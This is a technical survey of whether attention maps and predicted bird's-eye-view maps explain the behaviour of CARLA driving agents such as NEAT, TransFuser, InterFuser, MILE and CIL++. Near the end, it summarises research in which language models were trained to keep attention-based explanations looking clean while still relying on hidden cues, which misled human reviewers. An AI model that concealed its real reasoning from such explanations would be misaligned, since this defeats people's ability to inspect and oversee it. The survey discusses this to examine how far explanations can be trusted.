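This is a variant of the pointing game, a common test of saliency maps. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes the usual version, which takes the most salient pixel and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. NEAT's version needs no boxes because CARLA records the class of every pixel.

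To interpret a hit rate, we need to know how often a meaningless map would score a hit. The supplement gives no such chance rate, and it could be high, because "none" and "road" cover most of the ground and also appear in many patches. As an invented example, suppose NEAT predicts "none" for 50% of the locations, "road" for 45% and "obstacle" for 5%. Suppose also that 90% of patches contain some pixels of "none", 50% contain some road and 10% contain an obstacle. Picking a patch at random would then score

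$$0.50 \times 0.90 + 0.45 \times 0.50 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.68$$

Always picking a patch on the edge of the road could do even better. Such a patch contains both road and pavement, which counts as "none", so this rule would score about 95% without using the query. The real figures may be different, and 79.67% may be far above chance. A simple control would be to pair each query with the attention map of another query from the same scene. If the hit rate hardly fell, the test would mostly be measuring how common the classes are.

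Separate results for each class would also help, because the overall figure contains almost no information about traffic lights. Chitta and colleagues report that red lights make up about 0.01% of the points on the map and green lights about 0.004%. If the test drew its locations evenly from the map, it would land on a red light about once in 10,000 scenes.

The test also checks only the object's class, so a scene counts as a hit even if the query is about one car in a busy junction and the attention falls on another. CARLA would allow a stricter test, since a program can calculate which patch shows a given spot on the ground. Because the test uses the class that NEAT predicts, it also counts a hit when NEAT mistakes a shadow for an obstacle while the attention weight lies on a parked car elsewhere. This is reasonable for an explanation, which should show what the network based its answer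 on even when the answer is wrong, but a high score does not guarantee an accurate map.

The misses may be more informative than the hits, since a miss can reveal that a network uses information from an unexpected place. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) makes this argument about the pointing game in general. NEAT also has to classify ground that no patch shows, such as the road behind a van. It has to infer the class of that ground from the surroundings, so an attention map that highlights them may be faithful even if the test counts it as a miss.

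For these reasons, the overlap test measures plausibility. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) similarly criticises many pointing-game results for relying on what experts expect a model to use. Several well-regarded saliency methods sometimes failed in its tests on models whose reasoning was known.

### A patch's vector contains more than the patch

A high weight on the cyclist's patch shows that the vector for that patch was used to compute the answer. But that vector also includes information from outside the patch, because the convolutional network drew on pixels beyond it and the transformer then mixed the 192 vectors twice. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, argue that such mixing makes attention weights unreliable as explanations.

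For example, suppose NEAT gives the cyclist's patch a weight of 0.8, but the transformer built that patch's vector from 50% cyclist, 30% traffic light and 20% other patches. Through this patch, the cyclist contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the answer and the traffic light contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, although the map is dark over the traffic light. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout does this multiplication through all the layers. In their language experiments, its results correlated with the effect of removing words better than raw attention did. The same calculation would be easy to add to NEAT's maps, since the transformer has only two layers. It would still leave out the mixing in the convolutional network.

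The transformer also seems to matter little for NEAT's driving. Without it, the driving score was 62.93, compared with 67.04 and 64.41 for two training runs of the full agent. Leaving it out would make the maps easier to trace back to the image and lower the driving score by a few points at most.

Researchers could also change the weights directly, by setting the weight on the cyclist's patch to zero and sharing it out among the other patches, then check whether the decoder still outputs "obstacle". *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, describes similar experiments in language processing, in which very different attention weights left a model's prediction almost unchanged. If the same happened in NEAT, the map would be one of many that could produce the same output.

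### Attention for "what is here?" and for "where should I drive?"

NEAT plans its path with a separate set of queries. For each of four future moments, it queries nine locations in a 3 × 3 grid near the car. Each output contains an offset, which NEAT adds to the queried location to get a waypoint. For example, the location (0, 2) with an offset of (0.1, 1.8) gives a waypoint at (0.1, 3.8), in metres. The location (1, 2) should give the same waypoint, so its offset should be (−0.9, 1.8). NEAT averages the nine waypoints for each moment and passes the four averages to the controller.

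The cyclist 12 m away is outside this small grid. The query about the cyclist's position also returns an offset, but the agent doesn't use it for driving. The attention map for that query therefore explains why NEAT marked an obstacle on its bird's-eye-view map. To see what the plan was based on, a reader would need the attention maps for the 36 planning queries, whose weights might fall on the lane markings, the car in front or the cyclist.

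The published pictures don't include those maps. To make the pictures, Chitta and colleagues sampled locations at random until they found one with an obstacle, a red light or a green light, and drew the attention for that location. They published four frames in the paper and twelve more in the supplement. They concluded that NEAT consistently attends to the object of interest. The pictures support this conclusion for classifying objects but give no evidence about planning.

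Maps for planning would be easy to produce. The agent's driving score fell only from 67.04 to 64.70 when it used one randomly chosen query for each moment instead of averaging nine, so four maps per frame would be enough to explain an agent that drives almost as well.

The transformer's mixing would affect even these maps. The direct test is still to delete the cyclist and compare the waypoints, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) did in *Attention Is Not Relevance* with another CARLA agent.

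### The red light that brakes the car

Traffic lights are an exception, because NEAT's controller uses the predicted class directly. The agent looks for red lights with a further 512 queries, in a 16 × 32 grid over the map. If it finds one, it sets an indicator $r$ to 1, which makes the controller cut the throttle and apply the full brake, whatever the waypoints are.

Chitta and colleagues tested how much this matters by fixing $r$ at zero in a trained agent. Nothing else changed, so the fall in driving score from 67.04 to 47.62 is due to that change. The agent ran red lights and often then committed further infractions, such as hitting other vehicles in the junction.

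The indicator $r$ also explains why NEAT often stops a few metres before the line, while the expert stops at it. The controller brakes as soon as a red light appears on the map. Someone who watched only the camera picture might attribute the early stop to a car or a pedestrian.

A stop can still have two causes. The waypoints come from a network that learned to copy an expert who stops at red lights, so they may bunch up in front of the light anyway. A researcher can test whether the indicator was necessary for a particular stop by running the controller again on the same waypoints with $r = 0$. If the controller still brakes, the waypoints were sufficient.

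The obstacle class has no such connection to the brake. NEAT could draw an obstacle in the right place and still plan a path through it, because the controller never receives that part of the map. Information about the obstacle can affect the car only by changing the waypoints. By contrast, the controller in InterFuser, the agent presented in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022), uses the predicted objects to limit the car's speed.

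NEAT's steering, like UniAD's, doesn't always follow the waypoints. The controller normally steers toward the waypoint closest to 4 m away, but it steers toward the target point instead under some conditions, such as when the directions to the two points differ greatly.

### Does the attention improve the driving?

Chitta and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one component at a time. The table shows some of the results. The accuracy figures are intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of points labelled as a class in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number labelled as that class in at least one of them.

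| Version of NEAT | Driving score | Waypoint error | IoU, obstacle | IoU, red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent, first training run | 67.04 | 0.242 | 0.798 | 0.688 |
| Full agent, second training run | 64.41 | 0.252 | 0.800 | 0.707 |
| One round of attention instead of two | 46.13 | 0.249 | 0.827 | 0.717 |
| Three rounds of attention | 51.82 | 0.234 | 0.803 | 0.685 |
| Red-light indicator fixed at zero | 47.62 | 0.242 | 0.798 | 0.688 |
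| No training on the semantic map | 36.29 | 0.287 | – | – |

The largest drop in score came from removing the semantic loss, which trains NEAT to predict the class at each spot. Chitta and colleagues give the drop as "over 30%", but the table shows that they mean points. The score fell by about 45% relative to the full agent. They call the semantic loss the most crucial ingredient of NEAT's representation.

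Much of the gain from the semantic loss may come from the red-light indicator. An agent that never learned the classes can't detect red lights on its map, so it presumably lost the indicator too. Fixing the indicator at zero lowered the score by 19 points by itself, nearly two-thirds of the drop seen without the semantic loss. The remaining 11 points or so may come from better features for planning. This split is rough because each ablation was evaluated only once, but the gain doesn't prove that the planner uses the obstacles on the map.

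With one round of attention, the agent's map and its waypoints on recorded data were as accurate as the full agent's, but its driving score was about 20 points lower. Map accuracy would therefore not show a viewer which of the two agents drives worse. The driving score also fell with three rounds, which Chitta and colleagues attribute to that version being harder to train.

The evidence that the attention field itself improves driving is mixed. Chitta and colleagues built a hybrid that regresses its waypoints directly, without the attention field, and it scored 33.63 against 65.10 for NEAT. That gap overstates what the attention field contributes. AIM, a plain agent that also regresses waypoints and has no auxiliary tasks, scored 51.25, so something else must have lowered the hybrid's score.

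The benefit looks smaller against the other baselines. AIM scored 60.62 when it also learned to predict a bird's-eye-view map, and 64.86 when it instead learned to predict depth and the class of every image pixel. The second score is practically the same as NEAT's, so an agent without an attention field can drive as well as NEAT. However, this version of AIM learned from more detailed classes, and its score fell to 51.79 when Chitta and colleagues restricted it to NEAT's five.

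There is stronger evidence that attention helps NEAT classify what is on the ground. Chitta and colleagues trained a version of NEAT only to predict the map and compared it with a network that compresses the three images and decodes the whole map at once. The average IoU over all points on the map was 45.20% for NEAT and 27.06% for the other network. The other network never correctly identified a point as a red or green light, while NEAT's IoU was 13.40% for red lights and 15.60% for green ones. The table's figures for red lights are much higher because they come from a sample of points balanced between the classes, in which lights are far more common than on the real map.

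An IoU of 13.40% means that even this version missed many red-light points or marked many that were not red. Geiger's slides list over-caution as a weakness of NEAT, which sometimes failed to finish routes in time on the public CARLA Leaderboard. False reds may be part of the cause, since they would make the car stop for no reason. Recording the indicator whenever the car stands still would show whether they are.

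NEAT's results were competitive in 2021. Its driving score on the leaderboard was 21.83, behind two agents (31.37 and 24.98) that had trained on 10 to 100 times as much data. By June 2022 it was tenth, and InterFuser led with 76.18. On the 42 routes that NEAT's developers had designed, InterFuser scored 91.84. Recent systems come close to the maximum score on Bench2Drive, though those results are not directly comparable with these. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reached 95 with a successor to TransFuser, and *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 97.71 by adding separate driving skills and controllers to an existing model.

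## What a predicted bird's-eye-view map can show

What a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map can explain about a driving agent depends on where the map sits between the sensors and the controls. In NEAT, for example, the controller brakes for a red light on the BEV map the agent predicts, but it doesn't receive the obstacles on that map. Editing the map could therefore stop the car at a junction but couldn't make it avoid a cyclist.

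The map can be the planner's input, as it is for the "teacher" in *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). It can also be a bottleneck, where the agent predicts a map from its sensors and the planner gets no other information about the scene. The closest example, *Privileged to Predicted* (Özsüer, Akgün and Güney, 2023), uses reinforcement learning. TransFuser predicts a map as an auxiliary task, and no other part of the agent uses it. InterFuser also predicts a map as a side output, but its controller uses the map to set the speed. MILE, from *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022), decodes a map from the same internal state that determines its controls.

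A simple way to compare these designs is to imagine erasing an object from the finished map just before the agent acts.

| Position of the map | Example | Source of steering | Source of speed | Effect of erasing an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's input | *Learning by cheating*, teacher | Waypoints computed from the map | Same waypoints | Can change both |
| Bottleneck | Planner that reads only a predicted map | The map | The map | Can change both |
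| Side output, unread | TransFuser | Waypoints computed from features | Same waypoints | None in normal driving |
| Side output, read by the controller | InterFuser | Waypoints computed from features | The map, the waypoints and predicted traffic rules | Can change speed only |
| Decoded from a shared state | MILE | The state | The state | None |

### Maps that the planner reads

The teacher's map has seven yes-or-no layers: road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians, and green, yellow and red lights. Each pixel covers 20 cm, and the map given to the network is about 38 m wide. The network also receives the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and computes waypoints from all three inputs. The controller sets the target speed from the waypoints' average spacing and brakes if that speed falls below 2 km/h. To steer, it fits an arc to the waypoints and aims at a point on the arc.

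The teacher receives information about a pedestrian only through the map, so erasing the pedestrian and checking whether the waypoints move shows whether the pedestrian affected the plan. If the waypoints move farther apart, the target speed has risen, and the pedestrian was a reason for driving slowly. During training, Chen and colleagues rotated the maps by up to 5 degrees, shifted them sideways by up to a metre, and moved the correct waypoints to match. The teacher could only learn to follow these changes by using the positions of objects on the map.

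None of this applies to the "student", the agent that drives from a camera. It learns to reproduce the teacher's waypoints but receives only the camera image, the speed and the command. A true map placed next to the student's camera image would show what the teacher based its plan on, but the student may predict similar waypoints from other cues.

An input map can also prove that something had no influence. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner, trained by reinforcement learning, that takes a top-down semantic image as input. The planner commits many infractions when fast cars approach from outside the area the image covers. A car outside that area can't affect the plan, so this explanation of the infractions is much more certain than one based on an attention map.

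A predicted map used as a bottleneck would give similar certainty about a camera-driven agent, but only if the planner receives one definite class per cell. In that case, if the map lacked a pedestrian, the planner could not respond to that pedestrian. If the planner receives probabilities instead, a cell with a 10% probability of "pedestrian" may influence the plan even though the printed map shows plain road.

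When the predicted map is a bottleneck, every mistake in it reaches the planner. Özsüer and colleagues trained models to predict the representations that a reinforcement-learning agent would otherwise get from the simulator. BEV models trained on recorded data did not generalise to the different situations the agent met during its own training. The desired route and the zones where the car must stop were crucial parts of the representation, so a map showing only roads and vehicles would leave out information the planner needs.

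### Restricting a planner to what it attends to

Even when a planner certainly uses a map, the map doesn't show which objects affected the plan. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) tries to solve this by forcing a planner to select which objects to use. It modifies ChauffeurNet, a planner developed at Waymo. ChauffeurNet receives top-down pictures of an 80 × 80 m area from a separate perception system, showing the lanes, the route, the traffic lights and other road users.

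1. A convolutional network turns the pictures into a grid of 50 × 50 cells with a feature vector $f_i$ for each cell.
2. An attention layer gives each cell a weight $\alpha_i$, and the 2,500 weights add up to 1. The layer takes surrounding cells into account, because a pedestrian's relevance may depend on a crossing nearby.
3. The network multiplies each $f_i$ by its weight, attaches a code $v_i$ for the cell's position and combines all cells into one vector, $z = \sum_i g([\alpha_i f_i; v_i])$, where $g$ is a small network.
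4. The part that plans the path receives $z$ and a separate set of features computed from "dense" inputs, such as the geometry of the lanes.

The dense inputs bypass the bottleneck because when Kim and Bansal passed them through $z$ as well, either the attention spread out or the predictions got worse. Other road users can influence the plan only through $z$, and a cell with a weight of zero adds nothing to $z$ except a constant for its position.

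The resulting map is more informative than ordinary attention, but it can miss why the car slows for a bend, because the lane geometry bypassed the bottleneck. As with NEAT's image patches, a dark cell also doesn't prove that the planner ignored a vehicle there, because a neighbouring cell's features may contain information about that vehicle.

Kim and Bansal trained and tested the planner on about 60 days of recorded driving by real vehicles, not in CARLA. Adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet made its predicted positions less accurate and produced diffuse maps that highlighted everything potentially relevant. The bottleneck version had sparser maps and was slightly more accurate than ChauffeurNet without attention. Adding the position code made the maps sparser still but lost some of the gain in accuracy.

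The bottleneck therefore caused no measured loss of accuracy. However, these are open-loop results, which predict closed-loop driving poorly, so the bottleneck's effect on actual driving is unknown.

The paper also includes a few counterfactual examples. When Kim and Bansal erased the vehicles ahead from one scene, the attention moved to a stop sign. When they turned red lights green in another, it moved to the vehicles ahead. A good explanation should change in this way, but the examples don't show how far the planned path moved. In some failures, the planner gave little attention to oncoming lanes at a junction. Kim and Bansal accept that the planner may have neglected these lanes, or that it may have used them without the attention map showing it.

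A CARLA study offers stronger evidence that attention over a BEV grid can reveal a real fault. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) built a planner that attends to a 100 × 100 grid of BEV features computed from six cameras. Its attention maps had sharp peaks in distant, hidden or irrelevant places. When the researchers masked the outermost 20% of the grid on each side for an already trained agent, its driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 66.86 to 71.79. Since nothing else changed, the masked cells had probably been influencing the driving, mostly for the worse.

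Training with the outer cells hidden and the rest merged into blocks of 4 × 4 raised the score to 82.62. With blocks of 5 × 5 it fell back to 66.44, so the bottleneck can also be too tight. The average distance from the expert's path was 1.45 m with the full grid and 1.43 m with the best bottleneck, so an open-loop test would have shown almost none of the improvement.

Holtz and colleagues suspect that the original planner had memorised visual landmarks from the training routes. If so, a semantic map decoded from the same features could be perfectly accurate and still not show why the planner acted as it did, because the map has no class for landmarks that predict, for example, a left turn.

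### TransFuser: a map that nothing reads

TransFuser predicts a 64 × 64 map that labels the 32 × 32 m area around and ahead of the car as road, lane marking or other. It also predicts boxes around vehicles. The map has no pedestrian class, although TransFuser learns to label pedestrians in the camera image as a separate auxiliary task.

The agent computes the map and the waypoints separately from shared features. One network processes the camera images and another the lidar data, and a decoder draws the map from the lidar network's grid of features. To plan, the agent averages each network's grid over all positions, turns each average into a vector of 512 numbers and adds the two vectors. It computes the waypoints from this sum and the target point, and the waypoints determine both speed and steering. The agent doesn't use the finished map in this calculation, so erasing the whole road from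 the map would not change how the car drives.

The one exception is in Latent TransFuser, a camera-only version of TransFuser. After a long standstill, its controller makes the car creep forward unless a predicted vehicle box lies just ahead, so erasing that box would let the car move.

Learning to predict the map made little measurable difference to TransFuser's driving. When Chitta and colleagues retrained the agent without this auxiliary task, it scored 50.96, which is within the range of average scores from three training runs of the full agent (49.49 to 56.68). Removing all four auxiliary tasks lowered the score to 44.29, so they may help as a group.

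Jaeger and colleagues found a scene in which TransFuser's plan didn't match its predicted map. The agent was approaching a turn at night, in a town it had not trained in, with its target point beyond the bend. The map showed the road quite accurately, but the waypoints headed straight for the target point and took the car into the opposite lane. The plan didn't follow the shape of the road, even though the network clearly had information about it.

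Averaging over all positions may be the cause, since it discards much of the information about where things are. To test this, Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer that processes the grid cell by cell. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. The driving score rose only from 39 to 43, well within the variation between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues later found that the pull towards the target point persisted in agents with stronger scene features, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

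### Attention between TransFuser's camera and lidar features

Lidar measures distances and can't detect the colour of a traffic light. Such information can reach the lidar network, and hence the map, only from the camera network, through transformers that connect the two networks at four stages. Each transformer mixes 110 image elements with 64 lidar elements. Chitta and colleagues examined the last attention layer of each transformer in scenes at junctions. For each element, they checked whether any of its five largest attention weights was on an element from the other sensor.

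The table gives the share of elements for which this was true, as a range over the four attention heads. The last row gives the share calculated for five random picks from all 174 elements.

| Stage | Image elements attending to lidar | Lidar elements attending to image |
|---|---|---|
| First transformer | 99.99–100% | 0–1.45% |
| Second transformer | 39.71–99.99% | 0–0.26% |
| Third transformer | 7.58–99.99% | 98.09–99.98% |
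| Fourth transformer | 77.79–90.08% | 89.97–99.98% |
| Random picks | 90% | 99% |

Random picks would score about as high as the fourth transformer did, so its high figures don't show any preference for the other sensor, although Chitta and colleagues take them as a sign that TransFuser combines the two sensors effectively. The near-zero figures in the first two stages are more informative. The lidar elements' largest weights almost never fell on the image there, so the camera probably contributes to the map mainly in the last two stages.

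In example scenes from the fourth transformer, the largest weights fell near vehicles and traffic lights. Neither the examples nor the percentages relate the weights to the waypoints.

### InterFuser: a map that limits the speed

InterFuser's map covers 20 × 20 m in one-metre cells. For each cell, the agent predicts the probability that an object is there, along with the object's exact position, size, heading and velocity. The controller accepts an object if its probability exceeds 0.9, or if it exceeds 0.5 and is higher than in the surrounding cells. The controller then forecasts where the object will move.

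Steering comes from the direction of the first two waypoints, and the map has no part in it. For speed, the controller works out how far the car can travel along its planned route without a collision and subtracts a safety margin of 2 m. This gives the safe distances $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the next half second and the next full second. The controller then looks for the highest speed $v_1$ that satisfies

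$$(v_0+v_1)T \le s_1, \qquad (v_0+v_1)T + (v_1+v_2)T \le s_2$$

where $v_0$ is the current speed, $v_2$ the speed one step later and $T$ half a second. The speed may change by at most 2 m/s per step and may not exceed 6.5 m/s.

Suppose the car is driving at 4 m/s and the map shows a person standing 7 m ahead on the route. Both safe distances are then 5 m, and the highest permitted $v_1$ is about 2.7 m/s. Erasing the person from the map raises that limit to 6 m/s. The map therefore faithfully explains the speed limit in this scene, but it doesn't explain a swerve, which would have to come from the waypoints.

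Separate outputs for traffic lights and stop signs can also trigger an emergency stop. Without the safety controller, when the car followed the waypoints alone, the driving score fell from 51.6 to 43.9 and red-light violations rose from 0.02 to 0.10 per kilometre. *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* attributes 45% of the agent's failures to undetected objects, 15% to errors in properties such as an object's speed or heading, and 15% to misread traffic lights. Blaming an undetected object is reasonable here, because the controller cannot slow down for an object that isn't on the map.

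### MILE: a map decoded from the agent's internal state

MILE compresses the camera image, the route and the speed into an internal state, which also carries information from earlier moments. A small network turns this state into steering and acceleration, without waypoints. A separate decoder turns the same state into a BEV map with eight classes, including pedestrians and the three colours of traffic light.

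Editing the state could change both the map and the controls, but editing the finished map wouldn't affect the controls. When Hu and colleagues added random noise to the state's past values while the agent drove, the driving score fell from 62.1 to 48.8, which shows that the state matters. Because the noise disturbs everything in the state, the drop doesn't show that the controls depend on any particular object on the map. The decoder may use one pattern of numbers in the state to place a pedestrian on the map, while the controls depend on other patterns.

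MILE can also predict its own future states and actions without camera input, and it drove equally well when it did this up to 30% of the time. In one published example, Hu and colleagues decoded two possible futures from the same junction. In one, the car drives through a green light, and in the other, the light turns red and the car stops. They say the car stops because the model predicted the red light. That is likely, but the two futures come from different random samples of the state and may differ in other ways too.

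A more direct test would be to search for a small change in the state that removes only the red light from the decoded map, then recompute the controls. Even this change could alter information in the state that the map doesn't display.

### A pedestrian on the map whom the car still hits

An accurate bird's-eye-view map predicted as a side output shows that the information is present somewhere in the network, but not that the planner used it. Suppose an agent predicts such a map while planning waypoints, and in the last frame before a collision the map shows a pedestrian in the correct position. The network had detected the pedestrian by then, but the collision could still have many explanations.

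- **The information was lost on the way to the planner.** The decoder may read a detailed grid while the planner gets only an average of it, as in TransFuser.
- **Another cue outweighed it.** The planner may have responded to the pedestrian a little, while a green light or a target point further on kept the waypoints far apart.
- **The detection came too late.** At 6 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop, so it would hit a pedestrian who first appeared on the map 4 m ahead, even with a perfect plan.
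- **The agent misjudged the pedestrian's movement.** A semantic map gives a position, and the plan may have assumed that the pedestrian would walk on and clear the lane.
- **The controller didn't carry out the plan.** The waypoints may have bunched up in front of the pedestrian while the controller failed to brake hard enough.

The recorded waypoints can confirm or rule out a controller failure, and earlier maps show when the detection began. Deleting the pedestrian from the scene would help distinguish the other explanations. If the waypoints don't change, the information about the pedestrian was lost or not used. If they change slightly, something else probably had more influence.

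If an agent hits a pedestrian who is missing from its side map, the map alone doesn't show that the agent's perception failed. The decoder may give a cell a 60% probability of "road" and 40% of "pedestrian", so the map shows road while the planner works from features that still contain traces of the pedestrian. TransFuser's map can't show pedestrians at all, and its waypoints also depend on features taken directly from the camera network, which the map's decoder doesn't use.

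### Maps in the agents of 2025 and 2026

Some recent CARLA agents still produce top-down pictures of the scene. *AppleVLM* (2026), a driving agent based on a vision-language model, predicts semantic bird's-eye-view maps and measures their error against the true maps. *BEVDriver* (2025) outputs labelled camera images and top-down object detections, and presents them next to the simulator's labels as a form of explainability. A match with the labels is evidence only that the agent perceives the scene well.

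In two strong recent agents, the planner uses BEV features rather than a finished map. Holtz and colleagues' final agent, BevAD, succeeded on 72.7% of Bench2Drive routes. It predicts objects as an auxiliary task, but its planner works independently of those predictions. The researchers dropped other auxiliary tasks because early tests showed no clear benefit for closed-loop driving.

The planner in TransFuser v6, with which Nguyen and colleagues reached a driving score of 95, also attends to a grid of BEV features. It receives target points and radar-detected objects too, but these don't pass through the network that produces the grid, so a map decoded from the grid would omit them. The radar detections appear to improve the agent's driving, since a smaller version scored 91.6 with cameras alone and 94.2 with radar added.

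## Training agents to attend to chosen parts of the scene

In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres and colleagues found the attention maps of CIL++ unreadable even when it drove perfectly, so they trained its attention to fall on things a human driver would watch. The maps became readable and the agent drove much better. However, because the training directly rewards maps that look right, the fact that they look right is no longer evidence that they show why the agent acts as it does.

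### Pulling attention towards a mask

The method changes only the training and leaves the network as it was.

1. CARLA supplies the class and distance of every pixel. From these, a program draws a mask that marks vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs, lane markings and road borders. The mask reaches 20 m ahead in towns with single-lane roads and 40 m in towns with wider ones.
2. The program shrinks the masks for the three cameras to the agent's grid of 300 image patches and scales them to add up to 1. Each patch $j$ now has a target share $M_j$.
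3. Each of the four heads in the last transformer layer has a 300 × 300 table of attention weights. One row holds the weights with which one patch gathers information from all patches. Averaging over the heads and then over the rows gives $\bar A_j$, the average weight that patch $j$ receives.
4. The training loss combines the error in the controls with the mismatch between $\bar A$ and $M$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{act}\,\mathcal{L}_{act} + \lambda_{att}\,\mathcal{L}_{att}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{att} = \sum_{j=1}^{300} M_j \log\left(\epsilon + \frac{M_j}{\bar A_j + \epsilon}\right)$$

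The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{act}$, is the usual imitation loss, the absolute error in steering and acceleration. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{att}$, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another and is practically zero when they match. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The factors $\lambda_{act} = 1$ and $\lambda_{att} = 10$ weight the two terms. Porres and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda_{att}$ and chose the largest, so a larger one might have worked better.

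Suppose there are only four patches and the mask covers the first two equally, so $M$ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Attention weights of 0.25 on every patch give a loss of 0.69, and weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) reduce it to 0.22. Weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) also put a total of 0.8 on the marked patches, but they give a loss of 0.64. The loss therefore penalises the agent for concentrating on one marked object, even if that object is the only one that matters.

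The mask also depends only on the scene, so it is the same whether the command is to turn left or right, and whether the expert is braking or speeding up. If the attention matched the mask perfectly, the map would show the blurred shapes of nearby cars, people and road markings, with no information about the decision. A long lane marking would get more total weight than a pedestrian, because it covers more of the image.

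### How much the driving improved

The gains were largest when training data was scarce. With 4 hours of recorded driving, the success rate rose from 16% to 65%. With 2 hours, ordinary CIL++ never completed a route. The table gives results for the larger datasets, with standard deviations.

| Training data | Version | Success rate (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | Ordinary CIL++ | 41.33 ± 8.08 | 60.45 ± 4.60 |
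| 14 hours | Attention loss | 79.33 ± 13.01 | 85.67 ± 7.84 |
| 14 hours | Attention loss, noisy masks | 71.33 ± 6.11 | 80.36 ± 6.88 |
| 14 hours | Image multiplied by the mask | 66.00 ± 9.17 | 77.34 ± 6.93 |
| 14 hours | Mask added as an input channel | 42.00 ± 7.21 | 59.29 ± 5.49 |
| 55 hours | Ordinary CIL++ | 70.00 ± 5.00 | 36.46 ± 4.03 |
| 55 hours | Attention loss | 73.33 ± 5.77 | 58.23 ± 4.71 |

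The spread comes from repeating each driving test three times with different traffic, so it may understate how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained. A gain of 38 points is still too large to be due to chance. The 13-point advantage over multiplying the image by the mask is less certain.

The noisy masks contained random blobs that imitate the mistakes a network makes when labelling real camera images. Most of the gain remained with these masks, which matters outside CARLA, where nobody has perfect labels.

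With 55 hours of data, adding the attention loss barely changed the success rate but raised the driving score by 22 points. In that test, success only means reaching the destination, and a crash doesn't end the route. The infraction score rose from 0.51 to 0.70, so the agent with the attention loss hit fewer things or broke fewer rules on the way.

Multiplying the image by the mask gives a less successful agent but a more reliable explanation. It blacks out everything unmarked, so the agent can't use things like shopfronts or distant towers to decide how to steer, whereas the attention loss leaves the whole image visible. Multiplying by the mask also requires a second network to predict the mask while the agent is driving.

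### Whether a map trained to look right explains anything

Even before this training, a bright patch over a pedestrian in the attention map is only weak evidence that the pedestrian mattered to the agent. The evidence is weaker after training, because successful training would make the patch bright whether or not the pedestrian mattered. In this respect, the trained attention map resembles a bird's-eye-view map predicted as an auxiliary task, since both are outputs fitted to CARLA's labels.

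In one published scene, a pedestrian approaches and both versions of CIL++ brake correctly. The ordinary agent's attention map is unreadable, while the map from the agent trained to attend to chosen parts of the scene highlights the sensible objects. If the ordinary agent braked because of the pedestrian, then an agent can respond to the right cause without a readable map. If it braked for some other reason, the trained agent may have done so too.

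The fitted weights do have some connection to the action, because CIL++ computes its controls from the average of the last layer's 300 vectors. Ignoring the layer's normalisation and its small feed-forward network, that average is

$$\bar y = \bar x + \sum_{h}\sum_{j} \bar A^{h}_j\, v^{h}_j$$

where $\bar A^h_j$ is the average weight patch $j$ receives in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the value it contributes there, and $\bar x$ is the plain average of the vectors that entered the layer. The weights in this formula are the ones the loss trains, before averaging over heads. Averaging over the rows of the last layer is therefore a better choice than picking some earlier layer for its attractive maps.

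But the formula also shows how an unmarked object could still influence the controls. The term $\bar x$ bypasses the attention and weights every patch equally. A patch with a small weight can still have a long value vector $v^h_j$. The loss trains only the average over the four heads, so one head could give a billboard a weight of 0.08 while the map shows 0.02. Three earlier layers, which the loss doesn't constrain directly, may already have copied information about the billboard into the pedestrian's patch.

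Language models trained with a very similar loss do use such routes. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a task needed and penalised attention to them. Their penalty is $-\lambda\log$ of the total weight on all other words. The driving loss contains the same penalty. If $S$ is the set of marked patches, and we ignore $\epsilon$,

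$$\mathcal{L}_{att} = -\log \sum_{j \in S} \bar A_j \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(M \,\|\, \bar A_S\big)$$

where $\bar A_S$ is the attention within the marked area, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term is the penalty on attention outside the mask, and the second keeps the attention inside it in the right proportions.

In one experiment, a network classified biographies as male or female, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. It began with 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. After training with the penalty, it put almost none there, but its accuracy stayed at 100%. The same kind of network reached only 63.3% when the pronouns were removed from the text, so the pronouns were still deciding the answer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the network was still over 99% accurate, because it had already passed the information to neighbouring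 words. A simpler network that couldn't do this had made the pronouns' vectors longer instead.

The resulting maps also misled people. Three graduate students reviewed predictions from networks that relied on gender to predict whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps, but none when they saw the manipulated maps.

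Porres and colleagues' loss directs attention to things a driver needs, and they weren't trying to hide anything. An agent has little reason to preserve information about scenery that doesn't help it predict the expert's actions. Shortcuts do help with this, by definition, so they are the unmarked cues the agent is most likely to keep using, and the trained map would leave them dark.

Success nearly doubled, which is good evidence that the attention loss changed what the agent computes and not only its attention map. The gain has at least two possible explanations. The agent may now base its actions more on the marked objects, or the masks may have taught the network to recognise cars and lane markings, as an auxiliary task does, with the attention map as a by-product. The camera agent AIM also drove better once it learned to predict depth and pixel classes, without any attention loss. The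 large gains with little data would fit either explanation.

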